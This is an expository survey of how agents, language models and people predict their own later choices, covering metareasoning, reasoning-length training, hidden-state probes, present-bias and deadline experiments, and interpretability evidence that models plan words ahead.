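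A sequence model can also learn the correct behavior without an explicit causal model if the expert is available during training. The model predicts the expert's action and then takes its own. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what he would have done in that situation. Training corrects the prediction to match the expert's answer, but the history continues from the model's own action. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way learns to treat its past actions as interventions. The resulting agent acts as it would under Thompson sampling.

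Recorded demonstrations are not enough for this training. When the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may have been different in that recording. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described this as an open problem that a larger dataset of the same kind could not solve.

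Many agents need no remedy. If the model can see where the prize is, it learns nothing new from its own action, and both formulas give the same answer. The formulas also agree if no hidden fact influenced the expert. The delusion does little harm when observations soon reveal the hidden fact. Standard reinforcement learning also avoids the problem because it treats actions as inputs that the agent sets, not as events to explain.

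Language models are more prone to this problem because their own words and the user's are part of the same text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that wrongly says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, but when he asks again, the chatbot repeats the error because it treats its earlier statement as information about the menu.

### Agents that have to infer their own actions

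To avoid such delusions, an agent has to know which events were its own actions. Many neuroscientists think the brain keeps track by sending a copy of each motor command to its sensory areas, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

Some agents in active inference, the theory behind sophisticated inference, have no such copy and work out what they did from what they observed. Suppose a robot finds itself one square to the left of its path. Steering left takes it there 90 percent of the time, and steering straight makes it slip there 10 percent of the time. If it thinks it steers left as often as straight, it should be 90 percent sure that it steered left. If it knows it steers left only one time in ten, the two explanations are equally likely. Its prediction of its own habits therefore affects what it believes about its past as well as its future.

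*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares the two designs in two simulated navigation tasks. The action-aware agent knows its past moves and only has to plan the remaining ones. The action-unaware agent considers complete sequences of actions, infers which one it has probably been following, and decides whether to continue with it. It also has to learn how its actions affect the world without being certain which actions it took. Despite this severe disadvantage, it performed about as well as the action-aware agent on both tasks.

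## Deciding how long to think: models and tests

Most of the planners described so far do a fixed amount of planning, such as several hundred simulations per move, and then act. An agent can also decide whether to keep thinking. More thinking is useful only if it might change what the agent does, so the agent needs some prediction of what it would choose afterwards.

### The value of computation

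Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the standard account around 1990. The value of a computation is the expected value of the action the agent would choose after it, minus the expected value of the action it would choose now, minus the cost of the computation. If b is the agent's present belief and b′ its belief after computation c, then

VOC(c) = Σ P(b′ | c) · [ max over a of EU(a | b′) ] − max over a of EU(a | b) − cost(c).

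Suppose option A is worth 6. The agent estimates that B is worth 5, but further thought will show that it is worth either 9 or 1, with equal probability. If the agent stops now, it takes A and gets 6. If it thinks first, it takes B half the time and gets 9, and otherwise takes A and gets 6, for an average of 7.5. Thinking is therefore worthwhile if it uses up less than 1.5 in value.

The figure of 7.5 holds only if the agent will act on its conclusion. An agent that would take A whatever it concluded has no reason to think. If it would switch to B only half the times it should, thinking is worth 0.75 before subtracting what the agent loses by thinking.

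Good's theorem makes the same assumption about free information from outside. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing by thinking, because it would already know everything that follows from its evidence, but real agents often learn more by thinking than by observing. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, note that Good also proposed using the expected benefit of a computation to control search in chess.

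Which option an agent should think about also depends on whether the thinking could change its choice. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option X is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or −1.5, option Y is equally likely to be worth 1.75 or 0.25, and finding out the value of either reduces the agent's final reward by 0.2. If these are the only options, the agent should investigate X, because it would switch from Y to X if X turned out to be worth 1.5. Investigating Y couldn't change its choice, since even a Y worth 0.25 is better than an unexamined X, which is worth 0 on average. But if there is also a third option worth exactly 1, the agent should investigate Y first, because it would switch to the third option if Y turned out to be worth 0.25. An agent therefore can't give each option a fixed priority for thinking based on that option alone, as the Gittins index does for slot machines.

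### The regress and the one-step shortcut

Deciding how long to think also takes thought. If thinking about B reduces the agent's payoff by 1, it still yields a net gain of 0.5. But if working this out reduces the payoff by another 0.6, the agent would have done better to take A immediately. It could first ask whether the calculation is worth doing, but answering that question also reduces the payoff, and so on without end.

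*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that even the first step of this regress can take too much computation. For a broad class of planning problems, working out how best to divide time between thinking and acting takes appreciably more computation than solving the original problem. The agent may have to run its planner on the problem to model its own thinking, and by then it may already have the solution.

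A practical agent therefore needs a rule that takes little computation and that it can apply without further deliberation. The best-known is one-step lookahead, described earlier for exploration, which here treats each computation as the last before acting. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this rule in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions. They also showed that the rule's assumption does not hold in general.

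As in exploration, the rule fails when only several steps together can change the agent's choice. Suppose that A is worth 6 and B is worth 5 on average, but each of two independent considerations is equally likely to raise or lower B's value by 0.9. Working out either one takes time worth 0.05. One favorable result would raise B only to 5.9, so an agent that looks one step ahead doesn't think at all. But one time in four both results are favorable and B is worth 6.8, which is 0.8 more than A, so working out both gains 0.2 on average before subtracting the time. An agent that works out the second consideration only if the first is favorable uses time worth 0.075 on average, for a net gain of 0.125. To find this gain, the agent has to predict when it will continue thinking as well as what it will choose at the end.

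Hay and colleagues prove that, in their model, this shortcut never continues computing when the optimal rule would stop, but it may stop too early or choose a less useful computation. It is fully accurate when each computation helps less than the one before.

### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

Hay and colleagues avoid the one-step assumption by treating thinking as a planning problem of its own. At each point the agent either stops and takes the best action by its current beliefs, or pays for another computation and faces the same decision with new beliefs:

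V(b) = the larger of [ max over a of EU(a | b) ] and [ max over c of −cost(c) + Σ P(b′ | c) · V(b′) ].

This is Bellman's equation with an option to stop. The single number V(b′) stands for all the agent's later thinking and for the action it finally takes.

An agent can find an upper limit on its average thinking time without solving this equation. Under the optimal rule, the average number of computations is at most the value of complete certainty divided by the amount each computation subtracts from the payoff. In the first example, certainty about B is worth 1.5, so if the agent has to reach it through small steps that each subtract 0.1, it should take no more than 15 steps on average.

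The time an agent takes to decide on a particular occasion can be much harder to predict. Suppose that one action succeeds half the time and the agent can simulate another, whose success rate is unknown, but each simulation lowers its payoff by 0.01. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the optimal rule never runs more than 22 simulations, because each new result changes the estimate less than the last. If the rate is known to be either 1/3 or 2/3, there may be no upper limit. Equal numbers of successes and failures leave the agent as unsure as it was at the start, so it should continue. The agent is certain to stop eventually, but it can't predict when, even if it knows its own rule perfectly.

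Solving the equation exactly is usually impractical. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) instead estimates the value of a computation from a few quantities that are easier to calculate. The benefit of thinking should lie between the benefit of one computation and the benefit of complete certainty, so the method takes a weighted average of the two. For larger problems, the average also includes the benefit of certainty about the relevant part of the problem. The method then subtracts a multiple of the computation's cost, and learns the weights by trial and error.

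Callaway and colleagues tested the method on a task in which an agent predicts one of two outcomes and can run up to 29 simulations first. It scored at most about 5 percent below the optimum, and on average about 20 percent above the one-step rule. When they fitted the formula to the exact values, the multiple of the cost was 4.5 when computations had the lowest cost and 1 when they had a high cost. The multiple allows for the cost of later thinking, so it is a rough prediction of how much more the agent will think. The agent will probably run several more computations when the cost is low, but probably only one more when it is high. In this task, two or three summary figures could replace a forecast of every later thought.

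### What people inspect while planning

Psychologists can't observe most of the steps in a person's planning, so some have designed a task that turns them into mouse clicks. The participant moves a spider from the center of a web to one of its corners and collects the reward at each location on the way. The rewards are hidden at first, but the participant can click on any location to reveal its reward for a small fee. According to *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, the clicks serve as a proxy for the mental operations that lead to a decision. They let researchers study how a participant decides separately from where the participant moves.

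Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, used this method in four experiments. They worked out the strategy that maximizes the expected reward from the final route minus the cost of the clicks. They then compared what people inspected with that strategy and with simple rules such as best-first search, which always looks further along the path that seems best so far.

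The optimal strategy resembles best-first search in some environments but not in others. People adapted their strategies to the environment, and the optimal model generally described those strategies well across the experiments, while no single simple rule did. In the first experiment, people mostly searched best-first and stopped when one path was far enough ahead of the others. The value of computation explains why stopping then is sensible. If one path is worth 12 and the only other path is worth 4 plus a hidden reward of at most 5, revealing that reward can't change the choice and isn't worth any fee.

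People also departed from the optimum in systematic ways, which Callaway and colleagues think may reflect mental limits that their model leaves out. Felso's doctoral dissertation explores one such explanation. Someone who finds it especially tiring to look far ahead may be planning optimally once that effort is counted, even if the plan looks too short to an observer. A model that let several kinds of mental effort vary from person to person described people better than simpler models did. But the more of these a researcher can adjust for each person, the less a good fit shows that the person is planning optimally.

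The clicks show which information people paid for, but not how they decided to stop. A participant might estimate whether another click would change her route, or she might have learned to stop whenever one path is clearly ahead. Both methods produce similar clicks. Research cited in *Learning to select computations* suggests that people learn how to plan from experience, at least sometimes by model-free reinforcement learning, which doesn't require them to forecast the effect of another click when deciding whether to stop. Unlike ordinary thinking, clicking has a stated price and an exact result, which probably makes its value easier to judge.

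### Training language models to reason only when it helps

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is a series of tokens (words or parts of words) that ends with a special marker. At every token, the model can either continue or end the reasoning.

An agent could decide when to stop thinking by learned habit, stopping in situations like those where training rewarded it for stopping. Or it could explicitly forecast the gain from more thinking and compare that with the penalty for thinking longer. The two methods can produce the same behavior until the penalty changes. Suppose the penalty rises from 1 to 2. An agent that compares it with a forecast gain of 1.5 stops at once, but an agent with a habit learned under the old penalty keeps thinking until further training changes the habit.

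De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built the value of computation into training. Their reward for a chain of thought z, given a question x with correct answer y, is

R = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ · (number of tokens in z).

If reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a gain of only about 0.05. De Sabbata and colleagues had the model produce four chains of thought for each question, discarded those with below-average rewards, trained the model to imitate the rest, and repeated the process over five rounds.

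They compared the results with those of STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on every chain that led to a correct answer, whatever its length. The table shows averages over four sets of questions on science, common sense, mathematics and logic. "Easy" questions are those the original model could answer without reasoning.

| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions |
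|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, STaR | 47.4 | 223 | 195 | 128 |
| Llama 3B, value of computation | 50.1 | 171 | 145 | 72 |
| Llama 8B, STaR | 61.9 | 215 | 202 | 130 |
| Llama 8B, value of computation | 63.5 | 146 | 139 | 89 |

Both models reasoned for less time without becoming less accurate, but only the smaller one clearly became better at matching its effort to the question. It used 50 percent fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34 percent fewer under STaR. For the larger model, the difference was 36 percent with both methods, so the new reward shortened its reasoning on easy and hard questions alike. On a separate set of general-knowledge questions, the larger model scored 36.4 percent with the new reward and 40.2 percent with STaR, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

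These results support the idea that the model decides how long to think by learned habit. The reward formula needs the correct answer, which is available only during training, and the token penalty γ is also fixed during training. Afterwards, the model is given no explicit penalty to weigh against a forecast of how much thinking would help. It may still estimate internally how hard a question is, but the experiment doesn't test for that. De Sabbata and colleagues also did not test agents that use outside tools, where the model would have to consider the resources each call uses as well as its own tokens.

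Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, propose a design in which a model explicitly judges a problem's difficulty before starting, then chooses a strategy, and later uses the outcome to improve its judgments. They argue that models otherwise tend to commit early to a poor approach and rarely recover, but they have not yet tested the design.

### Reasoning to a requested length

A user can also tell a model how long to reason. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a small model on mathematics problems that each ended with an instruction to think for a particular number of tokens, between 100 and 4,000. The reward was 1 point for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for every token above or below the target, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowered the reward by 0.3.

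The model's average length came within about 3 percent of the target on mathematics problems, but missed it by 20 to 40 percent on other kinds of questions. These figures compare the target with the average length over a set of questions, so long and short answers can cancel out, and individual answers may miss by more.

At targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the model scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than a method that forces an ordinary model to stop or continue, often cutting it off in the middle of a step. The model must therefore have adapted its reasoning to the space available, rather than just stopping when it ran out of tokens. It may have forecast how much work remained, but it could also have learned to keep count and to reason briefly for small targets and more thoroughly for large ones.

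In a second version, the target was only an upper limit. This model often used as little as half the tokens of the first version, and it matched the accuracy of a comparable model with no length instructions. The user sets the limit, but the model has to decide when a problem needs fewer tokens. As with De Sabbata and colleagues' models, training rewarded good stopping decisions without requiring the model to state or calculate a forecast.

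### Estimating length and progress from hidden states

A model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally at each token, may contain information about how long it will continue, even if it never outputs a forecast. Yang, Wei and colleagues (*Fuel Gauge*, 2026) trained a very small network to estimate what fraction of a model's reasoning remains from its recent hidden states. They predicted the total length by fitting a straight line to the estimates and finding where it reaches zero. For example, if the estimate falls from 1 to 0.75 over the first 1,000 tokens, the predicted total is 4,000 tokens.

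They trained this network on only 200 chains of thought. On a set of difficult science questions, its predictions for the model Qwen3-8B had a relative error of 27 percent, compared with 50 percent for a method that always guessed the average length. The 27 percent figure covers predictions made throughout the reasoning, including near the end when little remains to predict, so it overstates how well the method could forecast the length from the question alone.

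Yang and colleagues also altered the hidden states to raise or lower the estimate. The model reasoned for longer when they raised it and stopped sooner when they lowered it, in close proportion to the size of the change. They take this as evidence that the signal is not an accidental correlation. The result does show that these internal features affect when the model stops. But the features might simply make the end marker more or less likely as the next token. In that case, they would be part of a stopping habit, and the forecast would exist only in the outside network that reads them.

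An estimate of a model's progress may also depend on little more than position in the text. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided chains of thought into ten equal parts and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict which part a hidden state came from. The best probe was right 36 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. On chains longer than any in its training data, the best probe for the same model was right only 21 percent of the time. They point out that a probe could make these predictions partly from the number of tokens written so far and the typical length of a chain.

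They then trained models to report their progress, from 0 to 100 percent, as they reasoned. On mathematics problems, the best model's reports were off by an average of 16 percentage points, more accurate than estimates based on position and typical lengths. Always reporting 50 percent would give an average error of 25 points if progress values were spread evenly. The model had learned to make an explicit forecast, but the researchers did not test whether it used its reports to decide when to stop.

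No forecast could be exact, because a model usually picks each token partly at random. After 1,000 tokens, one continuation might finish in another 1,000 and a second in another 3,000, so the same point would be 50 percent of the way through the first and 25 percent of the way through the second. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured this variation by restarting models several times from the same point, and found it was smallest for the largest of their three models.

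### Predicting success from the first few tokens

An agent deciding whether to think more would also benefit from knowing whether the thinking is likely to succeed. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether a model's hidden states contain this information early in its reasoning. He gave 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems to Qwen3-8B and trained probes on its hidden states to predict whether its final answer would be correct. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of correct from incorrect answers.

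Much of that score could come from recognizing hard problems. The model solved 85 percent of the easy problems and 32 percent of the hard ones, so a predictor given only a problem's group would score about 0.77. Within the groups, the probe scored 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, so it picked up more than the difference between the groups. David also limited answers to 512 tokens. Some failures may therefore be solutions the model had no room to finish, and the probe may partly be predicting answer length.

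David suggests that the model often recognizes that it is failing on a hard problem but has no way to correct course. The probe scores would fit equally well if the hidden states contained signs of difficulty that the model never uses to judge its own prospects. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to change the signal and see whether the model gave up sooner or tried another approach. David leaves that test to later work.

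## Experiments with people who forecast their own choices

Experimenters can find out what people believe about their later choices by asking them for a forecast, or by inferring one from what they pay for and sign up to. Experimenters can then compare the forecast with what people do.

### Sorting people into naive, resolute and sophisticated planners

Asking people what they plan to do may prompt them to form a plan they otherwise wouldn't have, and holding them to their answer turns it into a commitment. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, avoided both problems by having 50 students bid for the chance to play decision trees and then observing their choices.

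One decision tree has the same structure as McClennen's example with the $2,400. A student can take a 25 percent chance of £31, with £1 otherwise, or continue for a 25 percent chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for certain and an 80 percent chance of £50. At the start, she may prefer the plan to gamble at the second choice, which gives her a 20 percent chance of £50 overall, but if she gets there she may prefer the certain £30. A naive student with these preferences continues and then switches to the £30, which leaves her £1 worse off than if she had taken the first option. A sophisticated student takes the first option at the start, while a resolute student continues and gambles as planned.

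A student's bid shows what she expects to choose later. Naive and resolute students both expect to gamble, so they bid what the gamble is worth to them. A sophisticated student knows she would take the £30, so she bids only what the £31 option is worth to her. The second choice then separates the naive students, who take the £30, from the resolute ones, who gamble.

Hey and Lotito classified 25 students as most likely naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. Among the 28 whose preferences clearly violated expected utility, and who could therefore face the problem, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated.

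These labels are uncertain for individual students. People asked the same question twice give different answers 25 to 35 percent of the time, so Hey and Lotito fitted a model of each type to a student's 24 choices and bids and labelled the student by the model that fitted best. Naive and resolute students should differ in at most six of those 24 observations. The students also had little to gain from foresight, because naivety would cost them only £1 and only one in five played a tree for money.

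According to the model that best fits the naive students, they assumed when they bid that they would later make a particular choice, and they were wrong. Their behavior therefore doesn't show that people can plan without predicting their own choices at all.

Georgalos (2016) found almost the reverse in an experiment where participants chose investments without knowing the exact odds. Among those who were not neutral toward this uncertainty, most were sophisticated and only a few were naive or resolute. The proportions seem to depend heavily on the task. Hey and Lotito were surprised to find so many resolute students, and suggested that 15 minutes of compulsory practice with each set of trees gave the students time to settle on a strategy.

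### Predicting how much unpleasant work one will do

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked 100 participants over seven weeks to choose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They also asked participants to predict how many tasks they would choose when the work was immediate. Comparing choices about immediate work with choices about later work measures present bias, and comparing the predictions with the actual choices shows how much of that bias people foresaw.

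Participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which implies a β of about 0.83. According to the summary on Rabin's website, participants understood only 9 to 18 percent of their bias. Someone who would choose 100 tasks for next week, but only 89 when the day came, would therefore have predicted 98 or 99. In the model, her β is 0.83, but she believes it will be about 0.97 or 0.98.

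An error of ten tasks in a hundred is minor on a single day, but it can matter much more when a person can put the work off repeatedly, as with the postponed job in the network model. Suppose a chore takes 10 units of effort today and 10 percent more each day it is delayed. With a β of 0.83, she weighs doing it tomorrow as 0.83 × 11 = 9.1, which is less than 10, so she waits. She expects to do it tomorrow because she predicts that her β will then be 0.97, which would make waiting another day count as 0.97 × 12.1 = 11.7, more than the 11 units needed to do it then. But the next day her β is still 0.83, so she waits again. After ten days the chore takes about 26 units.

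Augenblick and Rabin also found evidence of projection bias, people's tendency to expect their later tastes to resemble their present ones. People can therefore mispredict their choices for reasons other than impatience.

The size of the present bias found in an experiment depends on how it is measured. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with those made when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain. Experimenters who carry out only one of a participant's choices, picked at random, may therefore underestimate how tempted people are in everyday life.

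### Gym contracts

A person who signs a gym contract is relying on a prediction of how often she will go. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied the contracts and attendance of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members with a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average and paid more than $17 a visit. They could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit, and they missed out on an average of $600 in savings over their membership.

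A $70 monthly fee saves money over paying $10 a visit only for someone who goes more than seven times a month. To choose correctly, a member needs to predict whether she will make more than seven visits, not the exact number.

But these members may have predicted their attendance correctly. A flat fee makes each additional visit free, so someone who expects to be reluctant to go might deliberately pay about $7 more per visit overall so that a charge at the door won't discourage her, much as the agent in the yoga example bought a deluxe membership to make itself attend.

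That explanation fits a second finding less well. Members on a monthly contract, who could cancel in any month, were 17 percent more likely to stay enrolled beyond a year than members who had committed to a full year. A member who keeps expecting to start going again, or to cancel next month, would behave like this. But the records don't include what members expected, so the evidence for misprediction is indirect.

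### Self-imposed deadlines

For two decades, the best-known experiments on deadlines came from a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. They reported that people set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them, that these deadlines helped somewhat, and that evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else helped more. The journal retracted the paper on September 2, 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs* (2026).

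The retraction followed two analyses of the original data files. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson showed in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026) that 18 of the 20 people with a single final deadline in the proofreading experiment had exactly the same number of corrections as another participant on each of three texts. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026) identified 13 final grades in the classroom experiment that did not follow the grading rule, 12 of which deviated in the direction that supported the paper's hypothesis. Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, accepts that much or all of it is false. Ariely has said that the data cannot be trusted and that he is not sure how this happened.

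Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 new participants. Each had three weeks to find errors in three texts, earning 20 cents per error and losing $2 for each day a text was late. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, another could set its own, and a third had only the final deadline. About 93 percent of those who could set a deadline for the first text did so. The groups did not differ significantly in errors found, days late or earnings. Many participants never finished, and even the group with evenly spaced deadlines, which handed in the most work, submitted only 52 percent of its texts.

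Hyndman and Bisin chose their sample size to detect effects as large as those in the 2002 paper, which were implausibly large. They could therefore have missed a modest benefit from deadlines.

Two other experiments suggest that deadlines can do harm. In *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) found that regular deadlines did not reduce procrastination on a long task. Hyndman and Bisin describe the task as logging 75 hours of study in five weeks for $95. More than 60 percent of participants with only the final deadline finished, compared with about 40 percent of those who also had weekly targets.

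Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, paid students $15 for each of three long word lists they alphabetized within two weeks. Students with no intermediate deadlines completed 47 percent of the lists, those with imposed deadlines 41 percent, and those who could set their own 37 percent. Only the difference between 47 and 37 percent was statistically significant. Letting students set their own deadlines therefore reduced their earnings by about $1.50 per list on average.

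### Why a demand for commitment is ambiguous

A student who sets herself a deadline appears to be a sophisticated planner. Someone without present bias would rather keep the option of waiting for a less busy day, so it seems only a person who expects to procrastinate would give it up. Wertenbroch argues that the demand for commitment is fairly robust across many studies, even though his own paper's results on the effectiveness of commitment no longer hold.

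But a naive student may also accept a deadline. If she is sure she will finish by Wednesday anyway, a Wednesday deadline seems to have no downside. Refusing a deadline is just as hard to interpret. The student may have no present bias, be unaware that she has it, or know about it and still want flexibility because her schedule is unpredictable.

People may also want commitment because they misjudge themselves in some other way. Bisin and Hyndman conclude that their students underestimated their own self-control, since those classified as present-biased worked through the three lists about as promptly as the others even without deadlines. They also conclude that the students overestimated their ability to finish a list and to persevere after a failed attempt. Many students began close to the deadline, made mistakes and ran out of time.

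The evidence for the first error is weaker than it looks. Bisin and Hyndman classified students as present-biased if their survey answers resembled those of students who had set deadlines. This assumes that setting a deadline is a sign of present bias, which is part of the question.

### Forecasts based on past cases

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published the standard experiments on it in 1994. Students finishing an honors thesis predicted they would need 34 days on average, but they took 56. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 49 days.

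Buehler and his colleagues found that people making these forecasts mostly imagined how the work would go and seldom thought about earlier projects. Remembering earlier projects did not help by itself, because people tend to treat past delays as exceptions. The optimism disappeared when students had to describe how the present task might turn out the way similar tasks had.

A forecast from past cases is less detailed than an imagined sequence of steps, but it can be more accurate. Suppose a student's earlier projects took 1.6 times as long as she expected. She can multiply her estimate of 34 days by 1.6 and get about 54 days, without knowing what will delay her. If she imagines the work step by step, she will probably leave out illnesses, broken printers and other interruptions that aren't part of any step.

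### Learning about one's own self-control

People often have enough past experience to predict their own choices but fail to use it. The gym members went 4.3 times a month and overpaid by about $7 a visit, or roughly $30 a month. At that rate, overpaying by a total of $600 takes about 20 months, which seems long enough for a member to notice how rarely she goes.

In *Learning About One's Self* (2022), Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann tested whether people have trouble drawing this kind of lesson. Participants predicted how much tedious work they would do on two dates. They were present-biased and at first largely unaware of it, but after the first date they revised their predictions about as much as Bayes' rule requires, even when the second task was different.

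The participants learned more from the first date than they had expected. A person who underestimates how much she will learn about herself sees too little reason to try things, just as a planner who overlooks the value of a test never runs it. Participants also had to state a forecast and soon saw how it turned out, whereas nobody asks gym members each month how often they plan to go. This may be why people learn in the laboratory but keep overpaying for gym memberships.

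### Habits and commitments in place of forecasts

People who predict their own choices badly can make those choices easier to predict by forming habits. Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, paid people to go to a gym a number of times during one month and found that attendance was markedly higher after the payments ended. A habit makes a visit both more likely and easier to forecast. Someone who has gone every Tuesday for months can count her past visits and assume she will go next Tuesday, without estimating how tired or tempted she will be.

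A commitment that cannot fail leaves even less to forecast. Once Odysseus had predicted that he would need the ropes, he only had to forecast whether they would hold, not how strongly the song would affect him.

Deadlines are weaker than ropes because people can miss them, so a person choosing one still has to predict how she will respond. Suppose that without a deadline a student starts a task in time with probability 0.6, and can try once more if her first attempt fails. With a deadline she starts with probability 0.9, but so late that she has time for only one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, her chance of finishing is

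0.6 × [1 − (1 − s)²] without the deadline, and 0.9 × s with it.

If s, the student's chance of succeeding on a single attempt, is 0.8, the deadline raises her chance of finishing from 58 to 72 percent. If s is 0.4, it lowers her chance from 38 to 36 percent. The deadline makes no difference when s is 0.5, so she only needs to know whether s is above or below that. A student who thinks her s is 0.8 when it is 0.4 will set the deadline and be slightly worse off, even if she is right about how much she procrastinates.

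## Evidence from inside language models that they prepare words in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, and its basic training rewards it only for predicting the next one. Yet it can write rhyming couplets. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model answered, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." It may have picked "rabbit" only at the end of the line, when it needed a rhyme and the words so far allowed one. Or it may have settled on "rabbit" before it began the line and chosen "like a starving" to lead to it. In that case, it used a prediction of one of its later actions to choose earlier ones.

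Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers have to examine the model's hidden states to find out which one it used.

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

If a probe (a simple classifier) can predict from the hidden state at the end of the first line that the second will end in "rabbit", the state contains information about that word, but the model may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later numbers, although the model needs no plan to produce them. The probe may also be making part of the prediction itself, by learning that lines ending in "grab it" tend to precede lines ending in "rabbit".

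An intervention changes a hidden state while the model is running. Researchers can set part of the state to zero, add something to it (steering), or replace it with the state from a run on a different text (activation patching). If a change at the end of the first line alters the last word of the second, the model's later output depends on what was changed. But a large enough change makes a model write nonsense, and the expected word disappears whether or not the model had prepared it. Careful experimenters therefore compare their changes with random ones of the same kind.

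Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if it has two effects. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it. Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model was planning forward. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so it was not planning backward.

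Only backward planning lets a prediction of a later action influence an earlier one. A model that plans forward but not backward stores what it will write at the end of the line but doesn't use it to choose the words leading up to it.

### Early evidence

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how well a single hidden state can be used to predict later tokens. In one example, GPT-J-6B is given "Madison Square Garden is located in" and is about to write "New York City". They copied its last hidden state into a run on an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model now wrote "New York City". With a prompt trained to bring out this information, they predicted later tokens correctly more than 48 percent of the time. A baseline that predicted the second token ahead from the token before it, using only how often the two occur together, was right 20 percent of the time.

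Much of this success came from text with an obvious continuation. When the model was at least 90 percent confident of its next token, the method correctly predicted the token after that 95 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent when the model was less than 30 percent confident.

A hidden state might contain information about later words because the model learned to prepare it, or because information that helps predict the next word also helps predict later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call these possibilities pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In ordinary training, an error on a later word also adjusts the computations at earlier words, so a model can learn to prepare for the later word. Wu and his co-authors trained a version of the small model GPT-2 without these adjustments. Its average prediction error was 3.40, against 3.28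 with ordinary training. A version that couldn't use earlier words had an error of 5.33. The version that couldn't learn to prepare therefore kept about 94 percent of the benefit of seeing the earlier text.

They also built an artificial task that a small network could do well only by preparing intermediate results in advance, and the network learned to do this through ordinary training. On natural text, preparation mattered more in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

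A representation of a later word can serve as a self-prediction even if it arose as a by-product. If "rabbit" is represented at the start of the line and influences the words that follow, the model is using information about its later action.

The Anthropic researchers tested for such an influence by intervening on the model's features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude 3.5 Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead and dropped the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. These results are evidence of both forward and backward planning, but they come from one proprietary model and a small number of poems.

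### How a planned "accountant" produces "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" in English is a simple test of backward planning, because it depends on the word that follows. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model needs some information about "accountant" before writing it.

In a study of Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, researchers broke down the models' internal activity into features, each of which ideally responds to a single concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" became active at the word "is". These activated other features that made the article "an" more likely.

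The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a", and the models in between improved steadily with size. When Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned word to zero, models that had correctly written "an" did worse. When they made the features five times as strong in cases the models had got wrong, the models wrote "an" much more often. Neither change had much effect on sentences that called for "a", probably because "a" is the default and needs no plan.

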